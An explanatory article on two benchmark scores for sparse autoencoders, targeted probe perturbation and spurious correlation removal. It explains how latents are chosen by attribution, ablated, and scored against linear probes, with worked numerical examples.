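# Scoring sparse autoencoders by ablating one concept's latents and testing the probes of other concepts

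## Sparse autoencoders, probes and why quality is hard to measure

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR) are two scores for judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks with which researchers try to split a language model's internal activity into separate, readable parts. Both scores are computed by switching off the parts of an SAE tied to a single concept and measuring the effect on simple classifiers that read concepts from the model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) introduced both scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) included them in a suite of eight evaluations, which has since become the standard one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited that suite and advised against using either score.

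### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called its activation vector. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in most of the experiments on TPP and SCR. SAEs can read activations from several places in a model, but for these scores they usually read from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

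Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than the vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This explanation assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat both ideas as hypotheses. They note that some representations are not linear, and that neurons can respond to mixed concepts even where features do not outnumber neurons.

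SAEs build on this picture. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, which measures how strongly that unit of the SAE fires on the token. The column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation it reconstructs has entries. The SAEs in SAEBench have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on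 activations from GPT-4.

Training involves no labels and no list of concepts. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the latent activations and so pushes them towards zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is.

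A toy case makes this concrete. Take an activation with three entries, $x = (2.1,\ 3.0,\ 3.8)$, and an SAE with six latents and no decoder bias. Suppose that only latents 1 and 4 fire. Latent 1 has activation 2 and decoder vector $(1, 0, 0)$; latent 4 has activation 5 and decoder vector $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 5\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 3,\ 4),$$

which leaves an error of $x - \hat{x} = (0.1,\ 0,\ -0.2)$. The squared error is 0.05 and the L1 term is 7, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the loss is 0.12.

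Two latents are active on this token. The average of that count over many tokens is the SAE's L0, and a low L0 means a sparse SAE. Most published work stays between about 20 and 200. Researchers care about L0, but the classic loss penalises L1 because a count doesn't change when an activation shifts slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. However, the L1 penalty shrinks activations that should stay large, and the SAE can reduce the penalty without becoming sparser. In the toy case, halving the activations to 1 and 2.5 and doubling the length of the decoder vectors would give the same $\hat{x}$ at half the penalty. Designers prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length one.

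Much of the work on new SAE types has looked for better ways to keep the number of active latents small. Five types recur in the experiments on TPP and SCR. The ReLU SAE, which some papers call Standard, is the version just described. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at $k$. The JumpReLU SAE, proposed in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), has a learned threshold for each latent, below which its activation counts as zero, and its training penalises L0 directly. Matryoshka SAEs have a hierarchical dictionary meant to capture both broad and fine-grained concepts.

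### Probes and zero-ablation

A probe is a linear classifier that detects one concept from activations. It classifies a text as an instance of the concept when $w \cdot x + c$ is above zero, where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a weight vector and $c$ is a bias. Training a probe requires labelled text. Many of the concepts for TPP and SCR come from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. For example, a probe for "nurse" is trained on activations from biographies of nurses and of other people. In SAEBench, each probe is trained on 4,000 texts and tested on another 1,000, with texts cut to 128 tokens.

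Probes are older than SAEs. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers used them heavily between 2016 and 2019 to test whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length were present in a layer's activations. In the two scores, a person chooses a concept, uses a probe to locate it in the activations, and then checks how closely the SAE's latents, which were learned without reference to that concept, correspond to it.

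The check works through zero-ablation, which means setting chosen latents to zero before decoding. One complication is the reconstruction error. If a researcher simply passed the altered reconstruction to the probe, the probe would also react to whatever the SAE had failed to capture in the first place. For TPP and SCR, Karvonen and colleagues therefore compute the error beforehand and add it back after the ablation. For a set $S$ of ablated latents the probe then receives

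$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i,$$

the original activation minus exactly what those latents contributed.

In the toy case, ablating latent 4 gives $x' = (2.1,\ 0,\ -0.2)$. The output of a probe with weights $(0,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ and bias $-2$ falls from 2.9 to $-2.1$, which flips its classification. A second probe with weights $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and bias $-1$ outputs 1.1 before and after, because latent 4 adds nothing in the direction of that probe's weights. A good SAE should produce this pattern on real concepts.

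Zeroing latents is a deliberately demanding test. Other tests steer the model by forcing latents to new values, sometimes large or negative ones. Large changes to a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more. Zeroing removes only what the chosen latents contributed, so, as Karvonen and colleagues argue, the concept's influence disappears completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it.

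### Reconstruction and sparsity as stand-ins

Ideally, researchers would grade an SAE by comparing its latents with the features the language model really uses, but nobody has a list of those features. Researchers know the true features only in artificial data they construct themselves. For years, they graded SAEs by the two quantities already in the training loss: how few latents fire and how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations.

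Besides the squared error, a common measure of the match is the loss recovered. The researcher puts $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$, lets the model carry on, and records how well it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when the whole activation vector is set to zero. A score of 1 means that replacing the activations with the reconstruction did not increase the loss. The zero baseline inflates SAE scores, because a model with a layer zeroed out predicts so badly that almost anything improves on it. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

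A good dictionary of a given size needs more active latents to reconstruct its input more accurately, so sparsity trades off against reconstruction. Researchers therefore compare SAEs at equal L0 and prefer the one with the smaller reconstruction error. Most of the newer SAE types were introduced in papers that used this comparison to argue for them.

Karvonen and colleagues give an example in SAEBench of why this can go wrong. An SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1 could have a separate decoder vector for every direction an activation might take, and scale the matching one to the right length. Its reconstruction would be perfect and as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing. Two biographies of nurses would generally activate two different latents with no overlap, and a person looking at either latent would learn only that this particular activation had occurred. Gao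 and colleagues had made the same point in a footnote a year earlier.

The problem also occurs in SAEs of finite size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, with dictionary size and L0 set to match. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs captured 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings, so failure is not inevitable, but it would have been hard to detect from the reconstruction figures.

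Sparsity can also distort a concept that the SAE does represent. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", firing both latents on a pig is redundant, so the loss is lower if the "mammal" latent comes to mean "mammal, except pigs". This is called feature absorption. The resulting latents look almost right. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary remainder. In these cases the training objective rewards a worse description of the model, and a better sparsity score partly reflects that distortion.

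The choice of stand-in matters because SAE research advances in small steps, such as a changed penalty or a new activation function. Researchers judge each step by comparing scores, and later work builds on the variant that scored best. As Chanin points out, if the score ranks SAEs badly, researchers pursue changes that only look like improvements and miss real ones.

### Detecting a concept and removing it

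Without a ground truth to compare against, researchers can test an SAE on concepts that people can name and label. This requires assuming which concepts the model represents, which Gao and colleagues consider a strong assumption and a major limitation of their test. But the score does at least depend on something other than the training loss.

One question about any such concept is whether one or a few latents detect it. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they fitted a small classifier to each latent separately and recorded the best result. SAEBench includes a similar test, sparse probing, which selects the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a classifier on only those latents. A high score means that the latents' activation correlates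 with the presence of the concept.

Correlation doesn't measure how much of a concept a latent holds. Suppose activations on biographies of nurses extend 6 units along the "nurse" probe's direction, and the SAE splits this among three latents that contribute 2 units each. If all three fire on every nurse and nobody else, each one detects nurses perfectly. But ablating one leaves 4 units, so a probe with a threshold of 3 still classifies every nurse correctly. A latent can also hold more than one concept. One that fires on both nurses and dentists detects nurses fairly well in a dataset with few dentists, but ablating it would also make the "dentist" probe less accurate.

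The other, causal question is whether removing a concept's latents also removes the concept. Karvonen and colleagues drew this distinction in their 2024 paper and based TPP and SCR on the causal criterion, which they called causal isolation. An SAE isolates a concept in this sense if ablating the concept's latents affects the probe for that concept but not the probes for other concepts.

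## The targeted probe perturbation score

TPP measures causal isolation, the extent to which ablating a concept's latents damages that concept's probe and no other. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each concept, find the latents that correspond to each concept, and test how ablating those latents affects all the probes.

The claim has two parts, completeness and selectivity. An SAE is complete if a small set of latents holds the whole concept. It is selective, which SAEBench calls isolation, if different concepts have different latents, so that ablating one concept's latents affects only that concept's probe. Suppose an SAE spreads "nurse" over 300 latents, none of which fires on other professions. Ablating 20 of them would hardly affect any probe, including the one for nurses, so the SAE would be selective but not complete. An SAE with a single latent for nurses and dentists, as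 in the earlier example, could be complete but not selective.

The score uses zero-ablation because of completeness. Two other tests in SAEBench use steering, which Karvonen and colleagues point out can succeed even when a concept is spread over many latents. The unlearning test sets 10 or 20 latents to values between −25 and −200 whenever they fire, in an attempt to remove dangerous biology knowledge. RAVEL copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to test whether the edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.

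Suppose 12 latents each contribute 1 unit along a concept's direction. Zeroing two of them leaves 10 units, and a probe will probably still detect the concept. Setting the same two latents to −5 instead leaves 10 − 10 = 0 units. Steering would therefore appear to remove the concept completely, even though the researcher had found only a sixth of its latents.

### From labelled texts to a grid of accuracies

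TPP needs a dataset in which every text belongs to exactly one of several classes. SAEBench uses two datasets with five classes each. The classes from Bias in Bios are accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The classes from a collection of Amazon reviews are toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific products, musical instruments, and electronics. Most other text classification datasets would also work. TPP was developed for this reason, because SHIFT, the debiasing method it generalises, works only on datasets with correlated labels.

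For each class, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe to separate texts of that class from a random mix of the other four. The probe's input is the model's activations, not the SAE's latents, so a researcher can train the probes once and reuse them for every SAE at that point in the model. Training makes 20 passes through the data (5 in the 2024 paper) in batches of 16 texts, with a learning rate of 0.001 and an L1 penalty of 0.001 on the probe's weights. Chanin warns that the penalty and the batch size both change the score, so scores from differently trained probes are hard to compare.

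A text of 128 tokens has 128 activation vectors, but a probe takes a single vector. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues average over all tokens except padding, because this gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum. They don't name a pooling method when describing TPP, but they probably average there too. In all their evaluations, they leave out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, since some SAEs weren't trained on them.

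Chanin describes a setup with four professions and probes trained on the SAE's latents, but the SAEBench appendix contradicts him on both points. The output of a complete TPP run, published on Hugging Face, also lists five classes for each dataset.

For each class, the evaluation then ranks all latents by attribution score, which estimates how much a latent contributes to that class's probe, and selects the top N to ablate. SAEBench runs the evaluation with N set to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500. Karvonen and colleagues base their main results on N = 20 because a person could still inspect that many latents by hand. Varying N also gives evidence about completeness, since an SAE has spread a concept more widely if disabling the probe takes ablating 500 latents rather than 5.

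The evaluation then zeroes the N latents of one class and measures the accuracy of all five probes, each on the test texts for its own class. Repeating this for every class gives a 5-by-5 grid of accuracies per dataset and budget, in addition to the five baseline accuracies measured before ablation.

As in the toy case above, the ablation keeps the reconstruction error, which makes the test stricter. If an SAE fails to reconstruct part of a concept, that part stays in the activation no matter which latents the researcher ablates, and the target probe can still use it. A poor reconstruction can therefore lower the score, even though the formula has no reconstruction term.

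The procedure takes little compute because it needs only the SAE and stored activations. The *SAE Bench* page on PyPI lists 5 minutes for setup and 2 minutes per SAE, measured on a single consumer graphics card with SAEs of about 16,000 latents. RAVEL takes 45 minutes per SAE.

### The formula and an example

Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ before ablation and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after ablating the latents of class $i$. The accuracy drop is

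$$D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}.$$

For $m$ classes, the score is the mean drop of the target probes minus the mean drop of the other probes:

$$\text{TPP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} D_{i,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} D_{i,j}$$

A large mean target drop is evidence of completeness, and a small mean drop of the other probes is evidence of selectivity.

Here is an invented example with three professions:

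| Latents ablated | Nurse probe | Professor probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Nurse | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Professor | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Attorney | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The target drops are on the diagonal. The nurse probe loses 0.26, the professor probe 0.18 and the attorney probe 0.22, which averages 0.22. The six remaining drops are 0.02 and 0.01 for the nurse latents, 0.01 and 0.05 for the professor latents, and 0.01 and 0.04 for the attorney latents. They average about 0.023, so

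$$\text{TPP} \approx 0.220 - 0.023 = 0.197.$$

The grid contains more information than the score. The difference between the target drop and the other drops is 0.245 for nurse, 0.195 for attorney and 0.15 for professor. Of the three sets of latents, ablating the professor latents does the least damage to their own probe and the most to another class's probe. Ablating either the professor or the attorney latents also damages the other's probe much more than the nurse probe, which suggests that this SAE has latents that the two professions share.

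The formula above differs from the published ones. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues give

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j).$$

Each bracket subtracts the old accuracy from the new one, so a loss of accuracy counts as negative. Taken literally, this formula gives −0.197 for the example, and better SAEs would have lower scores. But the reported scores are positive, and in the accompanying text a high score is good. The formula in the 2024 paper has the same reversed sign, and also has "max" in both places where SAEBench has "mean". That version would compare the least damaged target probe with the least damaged other probe and ignore the rest of the grid. It gives −0.17 for the example.

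The run on Hugging Face reports accuracy losses as positive numbers, subtracts the other probes' loss from the target probe's loss, and takes means. With two latents ablated per class, the target drops for the five professions are 0.229, 0.270, 0.267, 0.329 and 0.257, and the figure for the whole dataset is their mean, 0.270, rather than their maximum, 0.329. The final score is the average of the two datasets' scores. The computed score is therefore the one defined here in terms of drops, and the "max" in the 2024 paper is most likely a misprint.

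### Why ablation changes a probe's accuracy

Both the probe and the SAE's decoder are linear, so the effect of an ablation on a probe has an exact formula. Let probe $j$ have weight vector $w_j$ and bias $c_j$, and let $L_i$ be the set of latents chosen for class $i$. On the ablated activation $x'$, defined as before, the probe's output is

$$w_j \cdot x' + c_j \;=\; w_j \cdot x + c_j \;-\; \sum_{a \in L_i} z_a\,(d_a \cdot w_j).$$

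Ablation lowers the probe's output by the sum of each ablated latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the probe's weight vector. If the evaluation averages over tokens, the same formula holds with $z_a$ as the latent's average activation on the text, because averaging is linear.

A latent therefore affects a probe only if it fires on the text and its decoder vector has a component along the probe's weight vector. In a good SAE, a few latents fire on the target concept and point in the direction of its probe. Ablating them leaves another concept's probe unaffected if either condition fails for that probe.

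Accuracy changes only when the probe's output crosses zero. If the nurse probe outputs 4 on a biography and the ablation removes 3, the probe still classifies the text correctly, so accuracy doesn't drop even though the latents accounted for three quarters of the output. If the ablation removes 4.1, the probe misclassifies the text, and removing more makes no further difference. The target drop therefore reflects how many texts were pushed over the threshold, and gives little information about how much of the concept the latents held on each text.

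The formula also shows that ablating one latent can change the outputs of two probes that point in similar directions. Suppose the weight vectors for "nurse" and "dentist" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, perhaps because both probes rely partly on medical vocabulary. Suppose also that the SAE has a latent whose decoder vector equals the nurse probe's weight vector. When this latent fires with activation 5, ablating it lowers the nurse probe's output by 5 and the dentist probe's output by 3. The dentist probe's output changes even though the latent matches the nurse probe perfectly, because the two probes' weight vectors overlap, and that overlap doesn't depend on the SAE.

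The overlap reduces the dentist probe's accuracy if the latent also fires on biographies of dentists and ablating it pushes some of them below the probe's threshold. If the latent fires only on biographies of nurses, ablating it lowers the probe's output only on negatives, which stay correctly classified.

A negative dot product has the opposite effect. Each probe learns to tell one profession from the rest, so evidence that someone is a nurse can count against their being a dentist. Ablating a nurse latent, even one that fires only on nurses, then raises the dentist probe's output on nurses, which lowers the probe's accuracy if it starts to classify some of them as dentists.

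If the ablated latents fire only on biographies of nurses, the dentist probe can lose at most about 0.125 in accuracy, because with five classes and equal numbers of positives and negatives, those biographies make up about an eighth of its test texts. Any larger loss means the latents chosen for "nurse" also fire on texts about other professions.

TPP depends on the choice of classes as well as on the SAE. Classes that share vocabulary tend to have overlapping probes and shared latents, so they usually produce lower scores than unrelated classes. A comparison between two SAEs is fair only if it uses the same classes and probes for both.

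### The ceiling near 0.5

TPP is a difference between accuracies, but in practice even a perfect SAE would score only about 0.5. Suppose that a probe's test set is balanced and that ablation removes the concept completely. The probe then classifies every text as negative, which is correct for half of them, so its accuracy is 0.5. A probe with a baseline accuracy of 0.95 can lose only 0.45 this way. In the invented example, the baselines average 0.95, so the score of 0.197 is about 44% of the highest score one could expect.

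The ceiling isn't strict. An ablation that also pushed negatives above the threshold would take the probe below 0.5, and the other probes can gain a little accuracy, which adds to the score. Both effects should be small. In the run on Hugging Face, the target drops level off where the argument predicts. The SAE in this run is a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are its results at four of the seven budgets:

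| Dataset | N | Mean target drop | Mean drop of other probes | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 2 | 0.270 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Bias in Bios | 20 | 0.430 | 0.320 | 0.110 |
| Bias in Bios | 100 | 0.467 | 0.380 | 0.087 |
| Bias in Bios | 500 | 0.469 | 0.402 | 0.068 |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Amazon reviews | 20 | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.106 |
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 0.348 | 0.047 | 0.300 |
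| Amazon reviews | 500 | 0.421 | 0.092 | 0.329 |

On Bias in Bios, the mean target drop reaches 0.467 at N = 100 and hardly changes from there to N = 500. The largest drop for any profession is 0.491. These values suggest that the test sets are balanced and that the probes perform close to chance after ablation.

Once the target probes' accuracy is as low as it can go, ablating more latents can only lower the score, because it continues to damage the other probes. This is why TPP on Bias in Bios falls from 0.180 at N = 2 to 0.068 at N = 500. On the Amazon reviews, the target probes' accuracy still has far to fall at small N, and the score rises with N. The two datasets have almost the same score at N = 20, but the Bias in Bios score is the difference between two large drops in accuracy.

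On Bias in Bios, the other probes lose 0.179 on average with only five latents ablated per profession. Latents specific to one profession could cause an average loss of at most 0.125, so many of the chosen latents must fire on biographies from several professions. They may respond to something that most biographies share, such as talk of degrees and careers. On the Amazon reviews, the average loss stays below the 0.125 limit at every budget.

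Scores at small budgets are usually far below the ceiling. Chanin ran TPP five times on an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The mean score was 0.009 at N = 2, 0.069 at N = 20 and 0.400 at N = 500. For an SAE with about 32,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding means were 0.008, 0.026 and 0.127. A TPP score is hard to interpret without its budget. For example, 0.1 would be high for the Gemma Scope SAE at N = 20 but very low at N = 500.

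The baseline accuracy of the probes matters for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a version of the same model with random weights. The SAEs from the random model had higher TPP scores, even though that model had learned no concepts to separate. The researchers caution against treating the scores as a comparison of how well the SAEs separate concepts, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy and TPP is meant for comparing SAEs on one model.

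That caution is sound but explains only part of the result. A lower baseline leaves less accuracy to lose, so on its own it should lower the score. One possible explanation is that weak probes place more texts close to the threshold, where a small change in output can flip the classification.

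## How latents are assigned to a concept

To choose which latents to ablate for a concept such as "nurse", Karvonen and colleagues score every latent against the concept's probe and take the N highest-scoring ones. Their 2024 paper adds an optional second step, in which a language model inspects the chosen latents and rejects some.

### The attribution score

For a latent $a$ and a concept $c$, the attribution score is

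$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot w_c)\,(\bar z_a^{+} - \bar z_a^{-}).$$

The first factor is the dot product of the latent's decoder vector and the probe's weight vector. It is how much the probe's output changes per unit of the latent's activation. The second factor is the latent's mean activation on texts with the concept minus its mean activation on texts without it.

Suppose a latent's dot product with the nurse probe is 0.8, and its mean activation is 3.0 on biographies of nurses and 0.5 on other biographies. Its score is 0.8 × (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0. If the means were instead 3.0 and 2.9, as they might be for a latent that fires on any biography, the score would be 0.8 × (3.0 − 2.9) = 0.08, and the latent would rank much lower.

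Ablating it would still lower the probe's output on nurses by 2.4 on average, which could cause many errors. But the output would fall almost as much on everyone else, so the difference between nurses and others would barely change. The errors would come from the outputs shifting relative to the threshold. The second factor excludes such latents.

The score also has a simple interpretation. Take the probe's average output on texts with the concept and subtract its average output on texts without it. Because the probe and the decoder are both linear, this gap is the sum of all the latents' attribution scores plus a term for the reconstruction error:

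$$w_c \cdot (\bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-}) = \sum_a I(a,c) + w_c \cdot (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}),$$

where $e = x - \hat x$. If the nurse probe outputs 3 on average for nurses and −3 for others, a latent with a score of 2.0 accounts for a third of the gap. This is exact only when the probe and the SAE read from the same layer. Otherwise Karvonen and colleagues suggest approximating the score with attribution patching, a gradient-based method that needs extra passes through the language model.

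Chanin describes the selection differently. He says TPP picks the latents whose ablation most reduces the probe's accuracy, and SCR picks those with the largest difference in mean activation. The first rule could select the latent that fires on every biography. The second, which sparse probing also uses, does not use the decoder vector, so it could select a latent whose ablation has no effect on the probe. Probably only the description differs, at least for real language models. Chanin ran the SAEBench evaluations, and his mean TPP scores for one Gemma Scope SAE were within 0.012 of the published scores at all four budgets he compared.

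Because the attribution score is based on average activations, ablating a high-scoring latent may not cause a large drop in accuracy. Suppose two latents each have a dot product of 0.8 with the probe direction, and neither fires on non-nurses. One fires at 2.5 on every nurse, and the other fires at 50 on one nurse in twenty. Both have a mean activation of 2.5 on nurses and a score of 2.0. Ablating the first lowers the probe's output on every nurse, but ablating the second can change the classification of at most 5% of them.

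### Signed and absolute rankings

TPP takes the latents with the highest signed scores, because Karvonen and colleagues want only latents that "actively contribute to the targeted class". SCR takes the highest absolute scores, so a score of −2.0 ranks as high as +2.0. The sign depends on both factors, which gives four cases:

| Dot product with the probe | Mean with concept | Mean without | Score | Ranks high in |
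|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 | TPP and SCR |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | +2.0 | TPP and SCR |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | SCR only |
| −0.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | SCR only |

Latents with positive scores widen the gap between the probe's outputs on the two groups of texts, and those with negative scores narrow it. Ablating a latent from either of the last two rows would make the groups easier to tell apart on average, so there is good reason to exclude it from TPP.

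The papers don't explain why SCR includes these latents. The choice probably comes from SHIFT, the debiasing method behind both scores, in which a person reviews the latents that most influence a classifier and decides which to remove. A reviewer would want to see strong influences in both directions. SAEBench kept the ranking by absolute value but left out the review.

### When a latent for another class scores well

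The second row of the table is not a problem for an attribute with two values. If the probe detects "female", a latent that fires on men and lowers the probe's output carries information about gender, and anyone trying to remove gender should ablate it.

TPP has more than two classes, and evidence for one profession can lower the output of another profession's probe. For example, a professor latent can have a dot product of −0.8 with the nurse probe and a mean activation of 0.5 on texts about nurses and 3.0 on other texts. Its score for "nurse" is then +2.0, the same as the nurse latent's in the first row. The professor latent helps the probe reject professors but contributes almost nothing on texts about nurses.

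The mix of professions makes this less likely. With five equally common classes, professors are only a quarter of the negatives. A latent with a mean of 0.5 on the other three professions would need a mean of 10.5 on professors to average 3.0 across all the negatives. A nurse latent that fired this strongly on nurses, with a dot product of 0.8, would score 8.0, four times as much as the professor latent. Professor latents would therefore enter the nurse set mainly after the strong nurse latents had run out. This is more likely when N is large or when the SAE has concentrated "nurse" in a few latents, as a good SAE should.

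Ablating this professor latent raises the nurse probe's output on professors by 8.4 on average, so the probe may classify some of them as nurses. These errors can add at most 0.125 to the target drop. If the latent's dot product with the professor probe is 0.8, that probe's output on professors falls by 8.4, and its accuracy could drop by up to 0.45. Averaged over the four other probes, this adds about 0.11 to their mean drop. The two effects could nearly cancel in the TPP score, but the professor probe's lower accuracy would look like poor selectivity, even though the SAE has separate latents for the two professions.

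The published formula allows this case, and a signed ranking doesn't exclude it. Setting negative differences in mean activation to zero would guard against this, because only latents that fire more on the target class could then have a positive score. Neither the 2024 paper nor SAEBench describes such a step. Whether the problem occurs in practice depends on the scoring code, so anyone using the other probes' losses to judge selectivity should check that code first.

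It also makes the other probes' large losses on Bias in Bios harder to interpret. The chosen latents could be shared by several professions, or they could be specific to the wrong profession. Comparing their mean activations on each profession could distinguish between these explanations, which average losses can't do.

### The optional language-model judge

A high attribution score doesn't show that a person would recognise the latent as being about nurses, so Karvonen and colleagues tested a filter that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, as the judge. For each latent, they gave Claude the five passages that activated it most strongly in a sample of 10,000 web texts, with the activating tokens marked, and the five tokens that the latent's decoder vector most promotes in the studied model's predictions. They also gave Claude four worked examples of the scoring.

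The judge summarises the passages and the tokens, discusses them briefly, and rates the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. A 4 means that most of the evidence clearly relates to the concept, and a 3 means that about half does. A 2 requires some directly related examples. A 1 means that no example is directly related, but single tokens may have a distant connection to the concept's general field. A latent gets a 0 if it has no connection to the concept or if the judge finds no coherent description of it.

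Karvonen and colleagues kept every latent with a score of 1 or more, because they found that the judge often gave related latents a 0. This threshold is low, and the worked examples are also generous. One gives a 4 for "filmmaker" to a latent that fires on words about television and radio broadcasting. The researchers acknowledge that their standard is looser than that of most automated interpretability work, where the goal is a description that can be used to predict when a latent fires.

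To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at the disagreements. Cohen's kappa was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the researchers regard values above 0.4 as reasonable. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of cases. They may be too high, since the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to improve the prompt.

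The filter changed the scores only moderately. Across SAEs, scores with and without it correlated at 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for SCR. The shared variance (the squared correlation) is therefore 77% for TPP and 66% for SCR, so the broad pattern remains, but two SAEs with similar scores could switch order.

The judge made a clear difference for untrained SAEs. Without it, a ReLU SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its density. About 9,000 of its latents were active at a time, almost four times the number of entries in the activation vector. By chance, some of these latents will differ in mean activation between classes and point along a probe's direction, so ablating them can damage the probe. A judge looking for a coherent topic should reject most of them. Once training had made the SAE sparser, the results with and without the judge began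 to correlate.

The judge sees only indirect evidence, however. The passages come from general web text, and a latent may respond to something different in biographies. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which is about choosing latents to change a model's behaviour, says that the texts that activate a latent don't necessarily reveal its causal effect on the output. The promoted tokens give the judge some information about that effect, but none about the latent's effect on a probe.

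The judge also adds a lot of computation. With 50 latents for each of five classes, it makes up to 250 judgements per SAE and dataset, or 50,000 for a suite of 200 SAEs. Without it, the scores take little enough compute to track throughout training. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge to avoid this computation and the judge's possible biases. They report that both human and automated checks had found the latents chosen by attribution interpretable and well matched to their concepts.

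### How many latents to ablate

The ranking doesn't determine how many latents (N) to ablate. For the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until they saw statistically significant differences between SAEs, and found that larger models needed a larger N. They presented results for up to 50 latents but called the right choice of N an open problem, since nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should have for a concept. Their procedure also favours values of N at which the score appears to work, because a researcher who tries several values and stops at the first significant difference will sometimes stop at a chance result.

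In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 latents per concept as a compromise between capturing the whole concept and keeping the set small enough to inspect. The relative differences between SAE types were consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500. Chanin treats 10 as the standard number, though he also tests others. For a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, his mean TPP score rose from 0.025 with 10 latents per concept to 0.045 with 20.

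Any fixed N will also suit some concepts better than others. If an SAE has 3 latents for "nurse" and 40 for "attorney", N = 20 assigns 17 unrelated latents to "nurse" and misses half of those for "attorney". Ablating the unrelated latents can make other concepts' probes less accurate, which penalises the SAE for storing "nurse" in few latents.

In one of his tests on artificial data, Chanin constructed an SAE whose latents match the true features exactly. With ten latents ablated (N = 10), it had a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The misleading attribute in these tasks consisted of one or two features, so at least eight of the ablated latents represented something else, which may have contributed to the low score.

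### Bad latents or a bad choice

TPP and SCR test an SAE together with the rule used to select its latents. A low score can therefore mean either that the SAE has no small, separate set of latents for the concept or that such a set exists but the rule failed to select it.

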